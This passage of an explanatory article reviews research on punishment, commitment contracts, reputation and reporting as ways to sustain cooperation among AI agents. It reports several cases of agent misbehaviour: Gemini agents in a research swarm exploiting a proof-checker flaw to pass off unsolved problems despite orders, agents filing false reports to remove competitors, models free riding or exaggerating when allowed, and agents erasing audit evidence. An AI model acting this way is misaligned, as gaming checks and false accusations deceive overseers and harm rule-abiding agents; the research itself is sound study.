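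The last column shows what happened when better-earning models became more common. Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six configurations and ran 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics. With no mechanism, this removed the remaining cooperators. With repetition, mediators or contracts, it mostly removed the models that used the mechanism badly, and the rest cooperated almost fully. (There is no figure for reputation, because partners changed every round, which left no fixed match-ups to calculate it from.)

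That is encouraging, but the population could only move among six existing configurations, so selection could not produce a new strategy designed to exploit the others. Tewolde and colleagues leave purpose-built agents to future work.

The gains were also uneven across models, which the averages don't show. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude earned 0.85 points on average, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen3-30B earned 1.78, more than the 1.5 that each player gets from full cooperation. These figures varied a lot between repetitions, but they show that agents can sign a contract that benefits the group but leaves one member worse off.

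Contracts were less useful when agents only had to coordinate. Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt, which resembles the earlier choice between reserving compute for a joint job and working alone. Agents averaged 4.3 out of 5 with contracts, 4.7 with mediators and 4.8 with repetition. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did little or no better with contracts than in the unmodified game, possibly because contracts made a simple choice more complicated.

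More information does not always help: in the reputation experiments, agents did worse with the fuller record, although most of that difference comes from the trust game. They also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record yet. Most models cooperated far more in the gossip experiments, but those used a different game and mostly different models.

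### Why this does not compare commitment with punishment

The table does not show that commitment works better than punishment, because the mechanisms did not include costly punishment, in which an agent gives up points to reduce another's. The closest equivalent was refusing to cooperate with a past defector under repetition or reputation.

Enforcement was also perfect, because the software had an accurate record of what every player had done and never charged the wrong one (*q* = 1, *f* = 0). With less accurate monitoring, the payment would have to meet the same condition as a fine. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting gains a player 1 point, a payment of 2 deters defection only if *q* exceeds *f* by more than 0.5. Agents could write larger payments to make up for weaker monitoring, but they had no reason to in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether they would.

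Arranging a contract used up no points either, so ε was 0, the most favourable case for commitment in Han and colleagues' 2013 model. A fair comparison would therefore have to deduct points for arranging contracts as well as for punishing, and then lower *q* by the same amount for both.

### Plans that bind only if everyone accepts

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that must carry out a plan once they accept it, whereas an agent that signs a contract can still defect and pay the penalty. (This is a different team from the one behind the gossip experiments.) The agents are reinforcement learning programs, not language models. They try different actions and gradually favour those that bring more reward.

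In what Zhu and colleagues call a Markov commitment game, each time step has three stages:

1. Each agent announces the action it proposes to take.
2. Each agent sees all the proposals and accepts or rejects the whole plan.
3. If everyone accepts, all of them take the actions they proposed. If anyone rejects the plan, all of them choose freely.

Suppose two agents play the donation game with *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, and both propose to cooperate. If both accept, they get 3 each. If either refuses, both are free to defect and get 0. An agent risks nothing by accepting, because the plan binds it only if it binds the other agent too. Once both accept, neither can defect, so there are no fake committers to detect.

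A one-sided commitment to cooperate wouldn't work here because the other agent would earn more by defecting. Programs that read each other's code also avoid this problem, but agents in a Markov commitment game reveal only the action they propose for the current step.

Zhu and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of this game in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and that both agents prefer it to the other equilibria. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because an agent gains nothing by accepting plans if the other always rejects them. So the agents still have to learn to make and accept good proposals.

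Each agent learns three things separately: what to propose, when to accept, and what to do when there is no agreement. It also learns to estimate *Q*, the total future reward it can expect if all the agents take a given set of actions. Its decision to accept matters only if everyone else accepts, and it then gains

$$Q(\text{the proposed actions}) - Q(\text{the actions without a plan})$$

In a single donation game where both agents propose to cooperate, an agent's payoff from accepting the plan minus its payoff from rejecting it is 3 − 0 = 3. If the agent proposes to cooperate but the other proposes to defect, the difference is −1 − 0 = −1, so the agent learns to reject the plan.

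Learning what to propose is harder, because the result of a proposal depends on whether the other agents accept it. If an agent assumed that the other would accept anything, it would propose to defect and expect 4 instead of 3. The other would reject that plan, and both would get 0. The learning algorithm, differentiable commitment learning, therefore also calculates how a change in the agent's proposal affects the probability that others accept. This calculation requires the other agents' rules for accepting or rejecting plans, which the agents can share during training or estimate from each other's behaviour.

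Zhu and colleagues compared agents using their algorithm with agents that learned independently, agents that could sign contracts to transfer rewards, and agents that could follow a mediator trained to benefit the group. They report that agents using their algorithm learned faster and earned more across several social dilemmas, often because they reached agreements that benefited everyone.

The algorithm avoids the monitoring problem by assuming that the environment enforces every accepted plan. For agents that share an API, this would require software that controls all their calls. Requiring unanimity could also become a problem in larger groups. If each of five agents accepts a good plan 95 percent of the time, the plan goes ahead in only 77 percent of rounds.

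### Commitments during a bank run

Commitments can also help agents that want to cooperate but fear that others won't. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tested this with seven language models in three simulated financial settings.

In the bank run, fifteen depositors decide over twelve rounds whether to leave their money in the bank. Each earns about 11 percent interest if it stays to the end and the bank survives. If many withdraw, the bank has to sell assets for less than they would eventually be worth, and it may then fail. In debt rollover, eight lenders to one borrower decide whether to demand repayment or wait. Their loans fall due in four waves, mostly before the borrower's own assets pay out. In crowdfunding, fifteen investors can each pledge one unit to a project that needs fourteen units to launch, and they get their pledges back if it doesn't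 launch.

A depositor does best to stay if all the others stay, so a commitment mainly has to reassure agents that the others will stay rather than remove a gain from cheating.

Fu and colleagues compared three kinds of voluntary commitment with having no commitment mechanism. In the first, the bank, borrower or founder offered to pay agents that committed. In the second, the same party asked them to commit without payment. In the third, the agents formed a coalition among themselves. Paid commitments were binding for a fixed time, but agents could leave the other two kinds after giving notice. The software blocked any withdrawal that would have broken an active commitment.

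The table shows how often the bank survived, the borrower repaid everyone or the project launched. The numbers in brackets are the total payoff, scaled from 0 (the worst possible outcome) to 1 (the best).

| Mechanism | Bank run | Debt rollover | Crowdfunding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23% (0.22) | 17% (0.17) | 77% (0.79) |
| Paid commitments | 54% (0.51) | 51% (0.51) | 97% (0.82) |
| Unpaid agreements | 71% (0.62) | 63% (0.63) | 86% (0.88) |
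| Coalitions | 74% (0.74) | 57% (0.56) | 86% (0.92) |

The mechanisms helped much more in the first two settings because leaving early does more damage there. A depositor that withdraws forces the bank to sell assets at a loss, which gives the others a reason to withdraw too. In debt rollover, 26 of the 29 failures without a mechanism happened before any of the borrower's assets had paid out. An investor that waits before pledging to a project does no lasting harm, and most projects launched even without a mechanism. The main benefit there was an earlier launch, which mattered because pledged money earned nothing until then.

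Timing also explains why paid commitments raised the crowdfunding launch rate the most but the total payoff the least. With these commitments, projects launched in round 3.3 on average, hardly earlier than round 3.4 without any mechanism.

Paying agents to commit had another drawback, because any payment the bank promised became a debt that brought it closer to failure. The bank therefore made few offers. In the bank run, agents committed an average of 8.9 units under paid commitments, 10.2 under unpaid agreements and 11.9 in coalitions. Han and colleagues' models simply deduct the arrangement cost from the proposer's payoff, whereas here a high cost also weakened the bank that the arrangement was meant to protect.

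Fu and colleagues stress that agents have to commit early. When more than 45 percent of the funds were committed within three rounds, 82 percent of runs succeeded, compared with 37 percent when the share was 10 percent or less. This doesn't prove that early commitment caused the higher success rate, because a model that is less likely to withdraw would probably also commit early.

Fu and colleagues also conclude that the best mechanism depends on the setting, with coalitions doing best in bank runs and unpaid agreements doing best in debt rollover. Each also did best in its setting when they used four of the models to rerun both settings with better and worse financial conditions. But the differences between mechanisms are small compared with the differences between models. With coalitions, five of the models saved the bank in all 25 of their runs, while the two GPT models saved it in only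 one of their ten. All the agents in a run used the same model, so the study doesn't show how a few nervous agents would affect a mixed group.

The mechanisms also gave agents more information. Without one, agents learned only the overall financial position, one round late, and not what any individual had done. With unpaid agreements and coalitions, they could also learn how much others had committed, and the software guaranteed that these totals were true. One depositor that hadn't committed said it stayed because of such a total and the absence of withdrawals. In the bank run, agents outside a coalition reported about a 20 percent chance of withdrawing, compared with a figure that rose towards 53 percent without any mechanism. Some of the benefit may therefore come from reliable information about others' intentions. Fu and colleagues didn't include a condition in which agents announced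 their intentions without being bound by them, which would have separated the effect of this information from the effect of binding commitments.

### Pledges that bind nobody

An unenforced pledge doesn't change the payoffs of a public goods game. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) included a repeated version of the game with such pledges. Six agents played eight rounds, and in each round they privately chose how many of their 20 tokens to contribute. They could pledge an amount beforehand, send private messages and publicly accuse free riders. An inspection cost 2 tokens, and the penalty was 5.

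These sanctions were weak. The multiplier was 1.2, 1.5 or 1.8, so an agent that kept all its tokens gained between 14 and 16. A single penalty of 5 wouldn't deter the agent even if it were certain to be caught.

In each game, Zaman and colleagues put one of six models in the first position and filled the others with five agents running cheaper models. They varied the tested model's instructions, from forbidding manipulation to explicitly allowing it. They define a "promise–action gap", the average amount by which an agent contributes less than it pledged. Their main results, however, use the share of tokens the agent kept, which measures free riding but doesn't distinguish an agent that broke a pledge from one that never made one.

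The instructions had by far the largest effect on free riding. When they allowed manipulation, Grok 4 kept 96 percent of its tokens and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 99.7 percent. When they forbade it, Grok 4 kept almost none, but Llama 3.3 70B still kept 42 percent. A pledge from an agent whose behavior depends this much on its instructions would be hard to interpret without knowing them, and other agents usually can't see them.

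Unsurprisingly, changing the multiplier made little difference. With six players, a contributor gets back at most 0.3 tokens for each token it contributes, so at all three values an agent earns more in any single round by free riding. Telling agents that their final balance was their only measure of performance also had a small effect.

Penalties worked better when they were large and built into the payoffs. In another of the study's games, two copies of a model divided 100 tokens in proportion to how much each claimed to value them, so each could gain by exaggerating. The instructions stated that a false claim carried an expected penalty of 0, 80 or 250 points. This figure already accounted for the chance that an audit would catch the false claim, so the models didn't have to estimate it. At 250 points, exaggerating could never leave a model better off, and the five reasoning models almost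 stopped. Llama 3.3 70B, the only model without reasoning, exaggerated almost as often at 250 points as it did with no penalty.

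## Which assumptions of the models hold for AI agents

The models of punishment and commitment assume that every agent wants a larger payoff, so a fine deters cheating once the expected fine, *qF*, exceeds the gain from cheating. This works with an AI agent only if the fine affects something that the agent or its operator pursues. Llama 3.3 70B's rate of exaggeration hardly changed when it risked losing 250 points.

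### Penalties that an agent can ignore

If a program learns from rewards, its designer can subtract a fine from the reward. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites a study of pricing programs in which collusion fell towards zero as such a penalty grew. A language model usually doesn't learn from rewards while it works, so its prompt may be its only source of information about a fine.

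*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to the risk of a shared loss. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If they contribute fewer than 120 in total, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with a stated probability. A player who contributes an equal share of 20 keeps 20 if the group reaches the target. If nobody contributes, each player expects to keep 40 times the probability of escaping the catastrophe. Reaching the target is therefore worthwhile only if the risk is above 50 percent, and at zero risk any contribution is wasted.

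The table shows the average contribution per player when six copies of one model played together. All prompts used neutral wording, and those in the last three columns also said that only the player's own final cash payoff mattered.

| Model | No risk, goal not stated | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
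| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Stating the goal in the prompt stopped most of the wasteful contributions at zero risk, except with Grok 4.20. But Claude and Gemini still contributed as much at 10 percent risk as at 90 percent. Extreme caution might explain part of this, since a catastrophe leaves a player with nothing, but it can't explain all of it, because most of the models also contributed at zero risk when the prompt didn't state a goal. In a separate test, three models usually identified which choice earned more on average at each risk level, but their contributions still barely changed.

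Raising the risk of loss from 10 to 90 percent resembles raising *q* ninefold, except that here the loss falls on the whole group. These models contributed without much incentive, which benefits the group, but a model that overused a resource by default might be just as unresponsive to a fine. The evidence comes from five models playing one type of game, ten times per condition.

A fine can also work through the operator, who pays it and can change the agent's instructions. Taking away access works even if neither the operator nor the agent cares about the penalty, because an agent without a key can't make calls.

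Compensation, unlike a fine, can offset an agent's loss when its partner cheats regardless of the penalty. In the donation game with *b* = 4, *c* = 1, ε = 0.25 and δ = 4, a proposer with such a partner gains 2.75 if it can collect. A punisher with the same partner loses 1.25 if *k* is 0.25. At *q* = 0.25, the proposer loses 0.25 on average and the punisher about 1.06.

### Do successful strategies spread?

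Evolutionary models assume that agents copy whoever earns more. Something similar could happen with language models if an agent learns during a game, or if its user switches to a model or instructions that did better for someone else.

Huynh and colleagues tested whether models learn during the game by having each play with five scripted partners. For four of the five models, the type of partner explained 69 to 92 percent of the variation in contributions, and the risk explained at most 5 percent. If a player had always made the most profitable choice, risk would have explained half of the variation. The models played perfectly in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all of those the best choice happened to be the equal share. The models do react to their partners, but not reliably in ways that raise their payoffs. Qwen3-235B even contributed more when its partners contributed nothing.

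Willis and colleagues' simulation of 512 users covers the second possibility. Three models wrote strategies under either collective or selfish instructions. The simulations ran for 2,000 generations, and the table gives averages over the last 100. Welfare runs from 0 percent, the lowest total payoff possible in the game, to 100 percent, the highest.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
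| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common-pool resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups do better because some of them consist entirely of collective agents, who earn a lot and attract imitators. If half of all users give collective instructions, one in 16 groups of four has only such agents, but a group of 64 practically never does. In the public goods game, agents also gain more by not contributing when the group is larger, because the multiplier stays at 2. An agent that keeps a contribution of 1 gains 0.5 in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64.

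Huynh and colleagues applied a similar copying rule to their five models and found that a larger population could help. When the whole population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, the model that contributed least compared with the rest of its group. At 90 percent risk, groups reached the target 47 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent if a model was chosen at random. With 30 agents in randomly mixed groups of six, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed exactly its share, at moderate and high risk.

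Willis and colleagues enlarged the groups, while Huynh and colleagues enlarged the population around them, so the two results are compatible. Within a group, agents that contribute less always earn more than the others. Comparing agents across groups also shows that a group can lose everything if it misses its target.

Neither study observed real users copying one another. Willis and colleagues point out that their simulation leaves out brand loyalty and switching costs. Their results also depended on how strongly payoffs guided the copying. Companies may also choose a model for its price or because it comes with software they already use.

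If agents do not copy each other's strategies, some predictions about punishment change. Contributors who never punish would no longer replace punishers, and an operator could instruct its agents to keep punishing. But fines would also no longer remove cheats from the population. A proposer is in a better position than a punisher, because refusing to deal with a defector protects the proposer immediately, even if no agent changes strategy.

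### Declining to play when the resource is open

That protection depends on being able to refuse. In the donation game, a proposer whose offer fails gets 0, but on an open resource, an agent that rejects an agreement can keep drawing from the resource, and the others can't avoid being affected.

Suppose that four of the five users who share the stock of 20 agree on restraint and the fifth declines. As in the earlier example, the outsider gets 2.5 a round and each member gets 1.25. The four could threaten to abandon their agreement. If they abandoned it, all five would take 2.5 once and leave nothing. Members who expect to need the stock for more than two rounds would get less by carrying out the threat than by keeping the agreement, so the outsider has little reason to believe it.

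Some shared services are even less suited to commitment. In the API example of Willis and colleagues, the assistants are anonymous and can't negotiate, so none of them can propose a commitment. Willis and colleagues also mention a real case in which programs collecting training data overloaded several small code-hosting sites and took them offline. An agreement among the more careful operators would have protected those sites only if the other operators had joined or the sites had been able to block those that didn't.

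An owner who controls access can restore the missing option by giving keys only to agents that sign the commitment. Agents then sign because they need the resource, which makes the commitment less voluntary, but those that don't sign have nothing to exploit. Idowu and colleagues also list milder measures, such as limiting an agent to low-value interactions or suspending it for a fixed period.

Open access weakens punishment less, since a group can fine an agent that never agreed to anything. The group still needs a way to collect the fine, and expulsion requires the same control over access as refusal.

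### Cheats that return under a new name

Models of fines, reputations and expulsion all assume that a punished agent is still the same agent in the next round. Idowu and colleagues note that developers can copy, modify or restart an agent at almost no cost. In their example, a developer responds to a sanction on "Model A" by releasing "Model A.1", which differs in 1 percent of its parameters. There is no accepted standard for deciding whether Model A.1 is a new agent.

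The damage to reputation systems is easy to calculate. In Kim and Murase's model, rare observation does no harm because judgements then last longer, which makes a good reputation worth *b*/*q*. Now suppose an agent with a bad reputation can buy a new name for *s*, and newcomers start with a good reputation. A good reputation is then worth at most *s*, so helping pays only if

$$q\,s > c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad s > \frac{c}{q}$$

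With *c* = 1 and *q* = 0.1, a new name has to cost more than 10. The group could instead start newcomers with a bad reputation, but that would also hurt honest newcomers.

Expulsion is also weak if an agent can return under a new name without paying the entry cost again. Deposits work better if the group requires one for each new name before granting access, because it then holds the money already and doesn't need to know who is behind the name. A promise to pay compensation later is much weaker, since the agent that owes it may no longer exist.

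Groups can also attach sanctions to something harder to replace, such as the operator's payment account. That makes the operator responsible for every copy of an agent it runs. It also raises what Idowu and colleagues call the attribution problem, because an operator may be sanctioned for behaviour that nobody programmed and that emerged from interactions between several companies' agents.

### When agents do the monitoring

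In most of the models, *q* and *f* are fixed properties of a monitor. If the agents themselves report cheating, both depend on what the agents notice and what they gain by reporting it.

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, a Google DeepMind study from September 2026, describes agents that monitored one another without being told to. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*, 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems under orders not to cheat. They had solved 37 when one of them found a flaw in the automatic proof checker. Within 27 minutes, the group had used the flaw to pass off the other 34 as solved.

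About 14 percent of the agents cheated, including 5 percent who hesitated first. Another 24 percent refused and alerted others, and 62 percent never noticed anything. In *Can AI agents police each other?*, Kumari (2026) reports that one agent discovered the cheating by reading accepted proofs in the shared library after losing a difficult problem to another agent. A second agent tested the flaw before reporting it.

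Agents who noticed the cheating reported it in private messages, on a public board and in formal bug reports. Some demanded that the organisers disqualify the cheaters and reopen the problems, one stopped working in protest, and several proposed better checks. None of this stopped the cheating. Nobody was reading the bug reports as they came in, and the agents couldn't remove a false proof, block another agent or impose a penalty. In the models' terms, *q* was above zero but *F* was zero. The study describes a single simulation, so its percentages may not carry over to other groups.

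In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) ran three simulations in which agents could report one another for breaking rules. In the simplest version, every report permanently removed the accused. Half the agents were well behaved, and the researchers made the other half behave badly, either by training them on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice, or by instructing them to win at all costs.

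When agents competed to market products or run chatbots, those trained on harmful material filed many false reports against competitors, and the platform removed rule-abiding agents almost as quickly as rule-breaking ones. In a shared fishery, agents with the same training mostly reported real violations. Ye and Steinhardt argue that the reports differed because an agent in a market benefits from removing any competitor, rule-abiding or not, while an agent in a fishery benefits most from removing one that overfishes. Agents instructed to win filed false reports in the fishery too, and most of the agents were gone within three rounds.

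Ye and Steinhardt then tried four ways to handle reports more carefully. The score in the table is roughly how many times as likely the platform was to remove a violator as a rule-abiding agent, so 1 is no better than chance. The first three columns are for agents trained on harmful material.

| What the platform does with a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery | Fishery, agents told to win |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
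| Removes the accused immediately | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.81 |
| Checks the report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.24 |
| Checks it and removes the reporter if it seems false | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 1.62 |
| Gives more weight to reporters with a good record | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Does the same, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.91 |

Under the last rule, an agent starts with a reputation of 2/3, and the platform checks an accusation once the accusers' reputations add up to 2/3. With the penalty factor set to 3, one false report halves an agent's reputation, so it can no longer trigger a check alone, and a second halves it again. A new name would restore its reputation to 2/3. A rule that removed anyone who filed a false report also removed honest agents who had made a mistake or whom the checker had misjudged.

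These scores work much like the ratio of *q* to *f*, which determines how much cooperators lose to mistaken fines. In the five-agent public goods game, with a ratio of 1.1 and the smallest sufficient fine, a cooperator would lose an average of 4 a round, twice what cooperation is worth to it. With a ratio of 2.39, the loss would be about 0.29. How a platform handles reports can therefore determine whether punishment is worthwhile.

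Accurate reports don't guarantee sensible punishment. In Teo's experiment, some models fined high contributors. A platform also can check reports only if the evidence still exists. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) model audits and find that no penalty deters every agent if agents can easily erase the evidence.

False reports are also a problem when someone claims compensation under a commitment, because an accuser that receives the money has the same kind of motive to lie as the competitors in the marketing simulation.

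### Overuse that benefits nobody

In the models of both remedies, agents overuse a resource because they gain from it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found overuse that is hard to explain this way. In the scarcest version of their energy reserve, four agents together needed 11 kWh a round, and the reserve could regrow by at most about 9.2 kWh. The agents could have stayed roughly within that limit if each had switched off a little under 0.5 kWh of demand a round, but they emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs. After that, they had to take energy from the public grid, more than nine tenths of it in the second half of the runs, so the agents that overdrew the reserve suffered for it themselves.

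The researchers also calculated what purely self-interested users would do. Users who valued each round 95 percent as much as the one before preserved the reserve. To them, a shortage ten rounds away mattered about 60 percent as much as one today. Users who valued each round only 90 percent as much as the one before gave that future shortage about 35 percent of the weight of one today, and they drained the reserve roughly as far as the language models did.

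Self-interest alone therefore didn't make depletion inevitable. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the result a coordination failure, but they can't tell whether the agents planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve regrows or failed to anticipate one another. More reasoning helped Gemini a great deal but didn't help the other two models, which suggests poor planning is only part of the explanation. The benchmark is approximate because it considers only users who follow a constant rule.

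Qwen3-235B made a simpler mistake in the collective-risk game. Its six copies usually paid their share for nine rounds, but almost all paid nothing in the last, so they nearly always missed the target. After nine payments of 2, a player has 22 left. If the others pay in the last round and the risk is 90 percent, paying the final 2 leaves the player with 20, while skipping leaves it with 2.2 on average. The model also skipped as often when its payment was needed as when it wasn't.

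A fine would add to a loss that already fails to change the model's behavior. A commitment that makes the last payment automatically would solve the problem without detection or punishment. Huynh and colleagues calculate that 92 percent of the 323 failed mixed groups that included Qwen would have succeeded if its missing last-round payments had been made. An agreed limit on withdrawals might also help in the energy reserve, particularly if agents could see that the others were keeping to it. If overuse comes from bad planning, punishing it mainly takes resources from agents that are already short of them.

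### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No experiment with AI agents appears to have varied the chance of detection while comparing punishment with commitment. The closest is CoopEval, in which Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts with several other mechanisms, but enforcement was certain and agents couldn't give up some of their own payoff to punish one another. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, the reliability of reports varied widely, but agents couldn't commit in advance. Their simulated fishery already has a public message board and a way to remove agents. Letting the agents also sign catch limits, with and without the power to keep non-signers out, would test both punishment and commitment under the same unreliable reporting.
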